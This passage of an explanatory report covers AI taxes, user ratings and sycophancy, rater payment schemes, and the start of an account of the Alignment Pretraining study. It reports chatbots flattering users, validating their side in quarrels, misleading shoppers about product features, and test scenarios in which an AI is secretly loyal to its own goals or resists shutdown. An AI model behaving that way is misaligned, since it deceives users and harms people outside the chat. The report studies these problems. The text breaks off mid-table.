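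Grants for new public information look more promising. In the example, Open Future's share for public institutions is $51 million a quarter. At $10 per answer, that could pay experts to check 5 million answers on a site like Stack Overflow, far more than the site now receives. Grant makers could favor subjects on which models do badly and judge the work before paying for more of it. Applicants would still learn to write what grant makers like, but misleading an expert reader is harder than inflating a visitor count.

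Some of the money could also pay for checking the models. Faivre and Cen list funding AI oversight as a third purpose of taxing AI, alongside correcting harm and redistributing gains. A tenth of the $170 million would provide $17 million a quarter for independent tests of whether models reveal private information or mislead their users. The tests wouldn't reward any contributor, but they could uncover problems caused by bad data.

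### Changing what developers pay for

The charge could also depend on the harm. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output* that a German position paper of November 2026 proposes basing payment on AI output that directly competes with human work. An image generator that replaces illustrators would owe more than a program that finds faults in a company's private code. A charge on competing output would reflect the harm to creators more closely than one on total revenue, but Germany hasn't settled what counts as direct competition. A developer might call its news summaries a research tool to avoid paying. The change also wouldn't address privacy or flattery.

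A lower rate could also apply to developers whose training data passes an independent audit. The auditors could check, for example, whether people had agreed to the use of their medical records and whether the developer had removed leaked home addresses. If passing cut the rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, Anthropic would have saved $85 million in the third quarter. Savings that large would give developers a strong reason to clean up their datasets, but also a strong reason to show the auditors one dataset and train on another. The form in India's plan would do little to help catch this, because it need only list the categories, sources and general nature of the data.

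India's plan already makes one exception to the flat rate, under which the royalty would fall in proportion to the share of a developer's training data that is proprietary, meaning its own or obtained under a contract for training. If 40 percent of the data were proprietary, a 1 percent royalty would become 0.6 percent, and Anthropic's bill for the quarter would drop from $170 million to $102 million. This would encourage developers to sign contracts with people who hold useful data, some of whom might supply better data in return.

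However, it would also encourage developers to pad their training data. Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens of public text and adds 10 trillion tokens that its own model wrote. If the added tokens counted as proprietary, the bill would fall by half, or $85 million a quarter. Even at $1 per million tokens, generating them would cost only $10 million, plus the cost of training on them. If conversations with users also counted as proprietary, as they might, the discount would give developers another reason to train on their users' chats and ratings.

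## Chatbot users' ratings and flattery

Most of the contributions described so far take some work to produce, but a chatbot user can contribute with one click, by marking an answer with a thumbs-up or a heart. If the developer trains on these clicks, the answers that everybody gets can change.

### How a heart becomes a training signal

Users of the Meta AI chatbot give a heart to about one message in a thousand, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Meta's researchers collected a million answers, including 100,000 with hearts, and trained a reward model to predict which answers would get a heart. They then trained a chatbot on the reward model's scores, along with separate scores for helpfulness and safety.

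A single heart among 100,000 has almost no effect on the reward model, but the model learns the habits that people who give hearts share. Users often give hearts in emotional conversations and when saying goodbye, so the model gave warm farewells higher scores. Its scores did a poor job of separating true answers from false ones, and were sometimes lower for justified refusals.

Meta tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts each. Only the weight on hearts differed.

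| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent increase amounts to only 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Everyone who used that version got a model that scored lower on helpfulness and sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who hadn't finished talking.

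Training can also turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze this for answers that agree with a user's false belief. (Sycophancy is the usual term for a model's tendency to flatter or agree too much.) In an idealized version of training, the probability of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* becomes

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

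Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability before this training, $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ is how hard training pushes toward high scores. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 62 percent of the time. A standard reward model will then score it about 0.5 higher than a correction. If the chatbot agreed with the false belief 30 percent of the time before this training, it will agree 54 percent of the time when $\beta$ is 2 and 76 percent when $\beta$ is 4. A chatbot that started at 1 percent would agree less than 7 percent of the time even when $\beta$ is 4, so the danger is greatest where the chatbot was already unsure.

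### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case involves GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. OpenAI finished releasing an update to the model in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

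The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier chats. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI thought the ratings had probably made the problem worse, but its account doesn't separate their effect from that of the other changes.

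The update's results on OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions. The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of evidence that had helped shape the model.

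By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It promised to test for flattery before future releases, to let behavioral problems block a release, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

Complaints continued after the rollback. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied Reddit discussions from July to December 2025. One user with health anxiety wrote that GPT-5 gave them illness statistics without question, which made the anxiety worse. The researchers searched for words related to flattery, so their sample can't show how common the problem was.

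### Experiments on quarrels

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how flattery affects people who ask for advice about a conflict. Its three experiments included 2,405 participants in the United States.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault. Reddit users had decided that the person asking was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken that person's side. Each participant read an AI-written answer that agreed with either the person asking or the Reddit users. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to an earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the chatbot had instructions to treat the user's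 actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and whether they should apologize, do something to make things better or change something about themselves. The table shows how the flattering answers changed the average ratings.

| Experiment | Participants | Sense of being in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
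|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel, answer labeled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Participant's own conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Neither the tone nor the label significantly changed these results. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 percent of those who had received critical answers apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received flattering ones.

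Participants nevertheless rated the flattering answers 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they were also 13 percent more likely to say they would use the model again.

The results for real conflicts are harder to interpret than those for imagined ones. Nobody established who had been at fault, and the critical chatbot was instructed to condemn whatever the user had done, so some people may have become more willing to apologize when they had nothing to apologize for. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. And they measured what people intended to do, or wrote in a letter, rather than whether they reconciled.

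### The person who isn't in the chat

Suppose a man misses his sister's birthday dinner and asks a chatbot whether he should apologize. It tells him he was right to put his own needs first, and he gives it a thumbs-up. His sister, who is still waiting for an apology, can't rate the answer.

The first externality is the harm the answer may do to the sister. The second is that the thumbs-up makes the model slightly more likely to give other people the same advice, which may harm their sisters too. The man may also lose if the relationship suffers, but that loss is his own and he may eventually notice it. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. They didn't interview the other people in the conflicts, so the size of the harm to those people is unknown.

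Sometimes the people affected are strangers. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a case from the study in which someone hung trash on a tree because the park had no bins. The top answer on Reddit was that visitors are supposed to take their trash home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and criticized the park.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI classifiers to find conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions. In some, Claude called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave. The most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. These conversations also became more common in the rated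 data between late 2024 and late 2025, and the researchers couldn't determine why.

This doesn't prove that users preferred the distorting answers, because nobody knows how they would have rated different ones. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit such behavior, choosing the answers it scored highest neither reduced the problem nor made it much worse. So a reward model can be less biased than the users' ratings and still not protect the sister.

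### Corrections that help other users

Users' feedback can also benefit others. For *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected chats in which users had told a model what was wrong with its answer. An AI model classified 48 percent of the complaints as applying to anyone asking the same question, and the researchers kept only those, dropping complaints that reflected personal taste, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe.

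They then had models revise 1,000 of the faulty answers, once with the user's complaint and once without it. Another model judged whether each revision had dealt with the complaint. Including the complaint raised the success rate from 70 to 89 percent for a large model and from 26 to 53 percent for a small one.

Part of this gain is unsurprising, since it is easier to satisfy a complaint after reading it. The judge was also unreliable on these realistic cases, as its agreement with human reviewers was only 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second test is more convincing because the researchers planted errors in good answers, so they knew the right corrections. In that test, the judge's agreement with people was 0.81, and feedback raised the large model's success rate from 86 to 96 percent and the small model's from 43 to 78 percent.

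The study used written corrections, which contain much more information than a thumbs-down. When the feedback said only that the answer was wrong, the gain in the second test shrank to between 3 and 10 percentage points. The researchers left out positive feedback, so the results don't measure the value of a thumbs-up. They expect the benefits to carry over to training, which is how other users would get them, but they didn't test this by training a model on the corrections.

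### What paying for ratings would do

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a quarrel. Half get a flattering answer and half a candid one. If they all rate honestly, 80 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second approve. The table uses these invented figures to compare ways of paying the raters. In the last row, the developer counts silence as a lack of approval, as Meta did with hearts.

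| Payment and response | Ratings | Flattering answers approved | Candid answers approved | Thumbs-downs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment, 1% rate honestly | 10 | 80% | 60% | 3 |
| Per rating, everyone rates honestly | 1,000 | 80% | 60% | 300 |
| Per rating, half click at random | 1,000 | 65% | 55% | 400 |
| Per approving rating, half of the dissatisfied approve anyway | 850 | 90% | 80% | 0 |

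Paying for every rating would help the developer find faults, because it would hear from 300 dissatisfied people instead of 3. But flattering answers would keep the same lead in ratings, and the reward model would learn that lead more precisely. If some users clicked at random, the lead would shrink, but 250 of the 400 thumbs-downs would carry no information about the answers.

Paying only for approval would be worse. It would eliminate the thumbs-downs, which OpenAI says usually mean that something went wrong, and flattering answers would still have an advantage. The sister's loss doesn't affect the ratings in any row of the table.

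Either payment could also expose more private information. If the man pasted in his sister's messages, paying him a few cents for a rating could bring them into the training data with the rest of the chat.

The developer could in principle charge users for approving answers that harm others. But it would first have to identify those answers, and then it could correct the reward directly. Users who were charged would probably stop rating, and the developer would also lose their useful complaints.

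Paying for written corrections looks more promising, provided somebody checks them, but an AI judge might undervalue good ones. In realistic cases where only the revision based on feedback had fixed the problem, Don-Yehiya and colleagues' judge chose that revision 34 percent of the time for the large model and 54 percent for the small one. It tended to favor changes in style instead.

### Giving approval less weight

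A developer can also reduce the influence of ratings without paying or charging anyone. In Meta's live test, lowering the weight on hearts from 0.3 to 0.1 kept about a third of the increase in hearts and reduced the loss of helpfulness from 16 to 4 percent. The repeated goodbyes also disappeared. The researchers didn't measure whether the model gave better advice about conflicts. The experts whose judgments determined the helpfulness score may also like some flattery.

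Removing users' ratings entirely wouldn't eliminate flattery. The GPT-4o answers that took the wrong side in Cheng and colleagues' imagined quarrels came from a November 2024 version, five months before the update that added the new signal based on users' ratings.

The weight given to users' approval could instead depend on the subject. In Meta's test, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, so a developer could count approval fully when a user asks for help with code and much less when the user describes a quarrel. This would keep many of the useful ratings, but the Meta researchers didn't test it.

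Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted correction, which subtracts points from answers that agree with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing such agreement. But the developer has to know that the belief is false, which is much easier for a mistake in arithmetic than for the man's claim that his sister is overreacting.

Any of these changes could also take away support that some people value. Noshin and colleagues found that users dealing with trauma or isolation sometimes sought out affirming answers and felt helped by them. A reward model should distinguish comforting someone from telling them they did nothing wrong.

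### Asking later, or asking somebody else

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested delayed ratings by training two versions of a shopping chatbot, with an AI model playing the customers. One version learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the customer had learned something about how the purchase turned out. They then tested both on 200 people, who had to choose a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution.

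| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the versions. The first version tended to claim that products had features they lacked, which pleased people until they learned the claims were false. However, the purchases were simulated, and participants had little at stake.

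Delayed ratings should also help with some quarrels. In Sharma and colleagues' data, approval was well below average in conversations where users had acted on Claude's advice or sent messages it had written, and these users often showed signs of regret. But approval stayed above average where users had come to believe something false, probably because they hadn't realized it was false. The man will change his rating only if he learns that his sister is hurt and cares that she is.

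The developer also has to choose the right long-term measure, because counting how many users come back may reward flattery again. Han and colleagues found that people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to the model that flattered them.

Ratings from the people affected would address the sister's loss more directly. But to rate the actual chat, she would have to read what her brother wrote in private, and she might be as biased as he is. Neutral raters, much like the Reddit users who already give such verdicts, would avoid both problems but would hear only his side. None of these studies trained a model on ratings from the other party.

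A developer could start with pairs of volunteers who agree to discuss a past conflict. Each would describe it to the chatbot separately, and a month later both would rate all the answers. Since a reward model generalizes to new conversations, a few thousand pairs might be enough to show which kinds of advice both sides can accept. At $50 a person, 5,000 pairs would cost $500,000.

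## Payment rules for honest preference ratings

A developer that pays both sides of a quarrel to rate the same answers still needs them to report what they think. Some raters click without reading, and others submit a chatbot's choice as their own. A few may read carefully but exaggerate their ratings to pull the model toward what they like. These problems need different remedies, because careless raters want to save effort, while those who exaggerate want to change the model. None of the remedies deals with sincere ratings that harm others, such as the brother's thumbs-up for being told he need not apologize.

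### Exaggerating to steer the model

Suppose three raters decide how formal a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and their ideals are 2, 4 and 7. If they answer honestly and the developer uses the mean, the result is 4.33. The third rater can report 10 instead of 7, which moves the mean to 5.33, closer to her ideal. If the developer uses the median, the result is 4 either way. She could move the median only by reporting a number below 4, which would take it further from 7.

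The other raters can exaggerate too. If the first rater reports 0 and the second reports 2, the mean returns to 4, and nobody can do better by changing their own report. The chatbot ends up with a sensible level of formality, but all three ratings are false, so the developer can't use them to learn anything else.

Raters who only choose the better of two responses can still exaggerate. Someone with a mild preference for formal answers might honestly choose the formal one in 60 percent of pairs, because she also cares about other qualities. A standard reward model treats a higher percentage as a stronger preference, so she gains by choosing it in 90 percent. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when a developer pools anonymous ratings this way, a rater can always gain by overstating her preferences further. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a related result that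 pooling the ratings of people with different aims works like a Borda count. In a Borda count, a candidate gets a point for every rival a voter ranks lower, so voters can gain by ranking their favorite's main rival last.

These proofs are about incentives and don't show that raters behave this way. One rater among thousands has too little influence to gain much by exaggerating. Exaggeration is probably a greater risk with a small panel of experts, or with an organized group of users who want a chatbot to favor their politics.

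### What a strategyproof method costs

A method is strategyproof if no rater can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study whether training on ratings can have this property. In their model, each of *k* raters compares *n* pairs of responses. How much a rater likes a response is a weighted sum of the response's features, and each rater wants the finished model to give responses she likes. The developer wants to maximize average welfare.

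Existing methods are not strategyproof. The paper's example has two raters. We can imagine that the first cares only about humor and the second only about detail. Answer A has 0.5 units of each, while answer B has 0.75 units of humor and no detail. Honest ratings give A a total of 1 and B a total of 0.75, so the developer trains the model to give answer A. But if the first rater pretends to dislike detail as much as she likes humor, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins. She then gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the second rater gets nothing. In the worst case, a single rater can reduce average welfare almost to zero by feigning a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

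Ruling out such gains completely can also greatly reduce average welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* raters, any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, leave average welfare at no more than 1/*k* of the best possible level (a tenth with 10 raters), however many ratings the developer collects. The proof treats the possible responses as candidates in an election and applies a theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, which shows that a strategyproof voting rule either always follows the same voter or only ever chooses between the same two candidates. Such a rule works badly if everyone else disagrees with that voter or if nobody likes either candidate. The loss would be much smaller if the raters mostly agreed.

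The researchers avoid this result by assuming that the developer can adjust each feature independently. This excludes the example above, because the developer could add humor without reducing detail. Their method estimates each rater's weights from her choices, with a margin of error. It then takes the median weight for each feature and selects the model that does best under the least favorable medians within those margins.

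This makes the method approximately strategyproof. If there are *d* features, the most that a rater can gain by misreporting is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, so collecting four times as many ratings from each person halves it. Leaving out constants and a factor for how well the rated pairs cover the model's possible responses, average welfare falls short of the best level by at most about

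$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The first term is the loss from using medians instead of averages, and it shrinks as more raters join. The second comes from errors in estimating the weights, and it grows with the number of raters. If the developer doubles the number of raters, it needs four times as many ratings from each, or eight times as many in total, to keep the second term the same. This is an upper limit, so the actual loss may be lower.

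The first term seems to shrink only if the population's median preference is close to its average. Suppose a third of users would gain 0.9 from having medical terms explained, and the rest, who find the explanations tedious, would lose 0.1. The average is about +0.23, so the model should explain the terms. But the median is −0.1, so under this method it doesn't, because a method that ignores exaggeration also ignores real differences in how much people care. Adding more raters from the same population won't change the result.

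### Charging raters for their influence

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule takes account of how much people care and makes them pay for it. The economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed it between 1961 and 1973. Each rater states what every outcome is worth to her in money, and the developer chooses the outcome with the highest total. Each rater then pays the amount by which her participation reduces the total for the other raters:

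$$p_i = \max_x \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(x) - \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(x^*)$$

Here $v_j(x)$ is the value that rater *j* reports for outcome *x*, and $x^*$ is the outcome the developer chooses. The payment is the price of an externality. It equals $\Gamma$, the effect on others defined earlier, summed over only the other raters and with the sign reversed.

In the example below, one rater values style A at $3 and two raters value style B at $2 each.

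| | Value of A | Value of B | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | $3 | $0 | $0 |
| Rater 2 | $0 | $2 | $1 |
| Rater 3 | $0 | $2 | $1 |
| All raters | $3 | $4 | |
| Ten outsiders | $0 | −$5 | None |
| Everyone | $3 | −$1 | |

B wins by $4 to $3. Without rater 2, A would have won by $3 to $2. Her participation costs the other two raters $1 in total, so she pays $1. The same is true of rater 3. If rater 1 claimed that A was worth $5 to her, A would win, but she would pay the $4 that the others lost, leaving her $1 worse off than if she had told the truth.

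Now suppose ten outsiders each lose $0.50 if the developer chooses B. A is then better by $4 in total, but the developer still chooses B because the outsiders report no values. The rule prices only the effects that raters have on one another. If the outsiders also took part, the developer would choose A and nobody would pay anything. The main difficulty is therefore including the people affected, which a price doesn't do.

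Raters who cooperate can also escape the charge. If raters 2 and 3 each claim that B is worth $4, B would still win if either one were left out, so neither pays. They could do this even if B were worth only 10 cents to each of them. One person with two accounts could do the same. A rich rater can also more easily afford to report high values. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention several attempts to adapt such payments to training on human feedback, but they think financial incentives are often impractical.

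A developer could reward honest raters with influence instead of money. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) looks for rules under which, over many rounds of rating, honest raters gain more money or influence. Extra influence costs the developer no money, but it motivates only people who want to steer the model.

### Catching careless raters

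A common remedy for raters who just want to finish quickly is to include test questions with known answers, often called golden questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these should have clear answers and look like the other questions. For their golden questions, they use pairs of responses about which a reward model is almost certain.

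In one study, 90 people recruited on Prolific, a website for paid research tasks, chose the safer response in each of nine pairs. Two of the pairs were test questions, and everyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, the test questions looked like the rest. The other 45 got the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular response.

| Type of test question | Accuracy on other questions, if passed | Accuracy on other questions, if failed |
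|---|---|---|
| Looks like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The hidden questions were better at separating careful raters from careless ones. But everyone could earn the same bonus, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. A rater who disagrees with the reward model may also fail the hidden questions. If that model favors flattery, its "correct" answers could penalize people who prefer candor, so a person should check those answers first.

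Adding test questions helps less than ordinary statistics would suggest. In the paper's theoretical model, raters who face more questions can be surer of passing, so they reduce their effort until they only just pass. Uncertainty about who earns the bonus therefore falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ for *n* test questions. Using 1,000 questions instead of 10 reduces it only about 17-fold.

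Many comparisons have no correct answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies two ways to check raters on these. An expert can rate some of the same pairs, or the developer can show a rater the same pair twice and see whether she makes the same choice. The paper assumes that a rater judges a fixed share of pairs carefully and guesses on the rest.

Suppose careful raters agree with an expert 60 percent of the time, because tastes differ, but agree with themselves 95 percent of the time when they rate the same pair twice. A rater who is careful on 80 percent of pairs would agree with the expert 58 percent of the time and with herself 86 percent of the time. The expert check therefore has to detect a 2-point difference, while the repeat check has to detect a 9-point difference. On three of the four real datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, even an ideal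 expert would need to check roughly 100 to 500 ratings per person.

However, a rater who always chooses the longer response will pass the repeat check without reading anything. And raters who contradict themselves aren't necessarily lazy. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many people have no settled opinion on the questions of value they rate and make one up on the spot. No payment can bring out a preference that a rater doesn't have. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. Inconsistent ratings therefore don't simply cancel out, and removing them can change what a model learns about harm.

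### Checking users with a weaker model

Developers can't easily use these checks on ordinary users, who ask their own questions and won't rate the same answers twice. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes occasionally showing a user two answers, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker one. If careful users prefer the stronger model's answer 74 percent of the time, someone who pays attention to only a fifth of the comparisons and guesses on the rest will choose it about 55 percent of the time. Over 50 comparisons, a careful user would choose the stronger model's answer about 37 times and the inattentive user about 27 times. The method estimates each user's attentiveness from these counts and drops the least attentive users. A developer could also keep everyone and give attentive users more weight.

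Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users, with a reward model standing in for a person who reads carefully. They removed the 20 percent of users who seemed least attentive and trained a model on the remaining ratings. In four tests, its win rate against the original model rose by 1 to 6 percentage points, for example from 63 to 67 percent. Filtering made no difference when both answers came from the same model, because careful users had no reason to favor either one.

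The main analysis assumes that all careful users prefer the stronger model equally often and that the developer knows how often. But real users' preferences vary. Someone still learning English may prefer the weaker model because it uses simpler words, and the method would treat that person as careless. If the stronger model flatters more, the method would tend to keep the users who like flattery.

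### Paying raters according to other raters' answers

Peer prediction pays a rater based on how her answers relate to other people's, so the developer doesn't need to know the right answers. Paying only for agreement would encourage everyone to guess the popular choice. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) avoids this with a bonus and a penalty.

Suppose Ann compares responses X and Y, Ben compares Z with Y, and Cara compares Z with X. If Ann chooses X, she gains a point if Ben chooses Z and loses one if he chooses Y. She also gains a point if Cara chooses X and loses one if Cara chooses Z. Choosing Y reverses these gains and losses. If Ann finds X better than Y, she has reason to think that X is good and Y is poor, so Ben will probably choose Z and Cara will probably choose X. If she expects Ben to choose Z 70 percent of the time and Cara to choose X 60 percent of the time, she expects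 to gain 0.6 points on average by choosing X and lose 0.6 by choosing Y. If everybody chose at random, they would earn nothing on average.

Chen and colleagues prove that each rater earns the most by being honest if the other raters are honest. Raters also can't earn more by all switching to another strategy. The proof assumes that everyone's choices reflect the same underlying quality, with some random variation, and that if most people prefer X to Y and Y to Z, an even larger majority prefers X to Z. In real data on people's sushi and music preferences, which didn't fully meet these assumptions, honesty still paid better than misreporting.

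Under peer prediction, as with Shapley values for ratings, a rater who marks down flattery may lose money if most other raters like it, so she has a reason to hide her opinion. Peer prediction therefore works better for questions like "Which summary leaves out an important fact?" than for questions on which a minority may be right.

### Raters who copy a chatbot

Peer prediction can also fail when raters use the same chatbot, because their answers will agree even if nobody has read anything. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) correct for this by having the developer ask a chatbot the same questions. Raters then earn rewards only for agreement that the chatbot's answers don't explain.

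For example, suppose the chatbot prefers the first response in each of 100 pairs. Two careful raters each disagree with the chatbot on 30 pairs, and the two sets of 30 have 20 pairs in common. The raters therefore make the same choice in 80 percent of pairs. If we compare one rater's choice on one pair with the other's choice on a different, random pair, the choices match about 58 percent of the time. The difference of 22 points is the careful rater's score. A rater who copied the chatbot would always choose the first response and match a careful rater 70 percent of the time in both comparisons, so the copier would score zero.

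Zhang and colleagues tested the method on about 10,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. They replaced some of the human raters with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. The method scored a randomly chosen human rater above a randomly chosen cheat 85 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for a standard peer prediction method.

The method works best if the developer uses the same chatbot as the cheating raters. It also requires people to agree with one another in ways that the chatbot's answers don't explain, and such agreement probably becomes rarer as models get better at predicting human ratings. Raters who mix their own judgments with a chatbot's in more complicated ways may escape detection.

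The best evidence on how often paid participants use AI concerns written answers. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed participants about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and recorded when they copied and pasted text. In the five-minute version, they flagged 8 percent of participants on Prolific and 83.7 percent on Amazon Mechanical Turk as likely AI users. When they asked another group on Prolific not to use AI, they found no sign of it. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but led to many useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

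The flagged participants also gave different answers to multiple-choice questions. For example, they said they were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private places such as bedrooms. Xu and Malkin couldn't tell whether a chatbot had chosen these answers or people had clicked carelessly. Either way, a developer who trained on these answers would underestimate how much people value privacy.

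For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself. Copied preference ratings are harder to notice because a click has no writing style. Xu and Malkin collected their data before AI agents that can operate a web browser became widely available, so their figures may be too low for today.

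### Whether higher pay buys better ratings

Little direct evidence exists on how pay affects the quality of chatbot ratings, and the best-known experiments long predate ChatGPT and used other tasks. In 2009 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts reported that higher pay led Mechanical Turk workers to complete more tasks, such as putting traffic pictures in order, but not to do them more accurately. Better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so the higher rate didn't feel generous to them.

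Paying specifically for good work can be more effective. In 2015 Chien-Ju Ho, Aleksandrs Slivkins, Siddharth Suri and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan found that bonuses for quality improved work on some tasks, including proofreading, if they were large enough for workers to care about. The bonuses had no effect on tasks that people couldn't do better by trying harder.

Choosing raters carefully may matter more than the rate of pay. Xu and Malkin paid $1.25 for the five-minute survey on both websites, but they suspected AI use about ten times as often on one as on the other. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) reports on a task in which people judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. Online workers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 workers, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students cost $68.75 and were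 right 80.8 percent of the time, compared with 68.5 percent for online workers who described themselves as experts in English. The student group was too small for the difference in accuracy to be conclusive, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of pay from the effect of hiring different people.

A quality bonus for chatbot raters would probably help most on tasks where effort improves the rating, such as checking whether a medical answer is true. It would do little for a choice between two equally friendly greetings.

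## An experiment on what text about AI does to models

Paid raters know their answers will train a model, but people who write stories about murderous robots, or essays warning that AI could escape human control, are usually thinking only of human readers. Developers train models on this text too. A model that has learned from thousands of stories about treacherous AIs might predict treachery when a developer tells it that it is an AI assistant. Turner (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, asked developers to test for this effect. Misalignment here means behavior that goes against what a model's developers and users intend, such as deceiving them or resisting shutdown.

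In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the first controlled study of how text about AI affects the models trained on it. They trained several language models from scratch, changing only the text about AI in the training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is very small by today's standards, and cost about $35,000 to train.

### How the experiment worked

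The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 articles, essays and podcast transcripts about AI safety and had it write 2,671 test questions. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developer's official goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The misalignment score is the percentage of questions on which a model chooses the bad action, averaged over eight ways of presenting each question. Half of these reverse the order of the actions, so a model that always chose the first action would score 50 percent, the same as guessing.

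For each question, other AI models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI chooses the good action and about 2,800 in which it chooses the bad one. The documents resemble research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, science fiction passages and film summaries, and they explain why the AI didn't choose the other action. To check whether models learned more than the answers to particular questions, the researchers had Claude write another 1,503 questions from a textbook on AI safety and made no documents for those.

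All the models were trained on about 550 billion tokens, mostly web pages. One got this text unchanged. For another, the researchers used a list of words and phrases, such as "OpenAI" and "HAL 9000", to remove most text about AI. They replaced the removed text, about 9 percent of the total, with repeats of the rest. Other models got the ordinary text plus documents about AI behaving badly or well. These documents made up about 1 percent of the total when the researchers added them throughout training, and about 0.1 percent when they added them only at the end.

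### What the models chose

The table shows the misalignment scores. The last column gives the scores after later training, when the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions | Matching questions, after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
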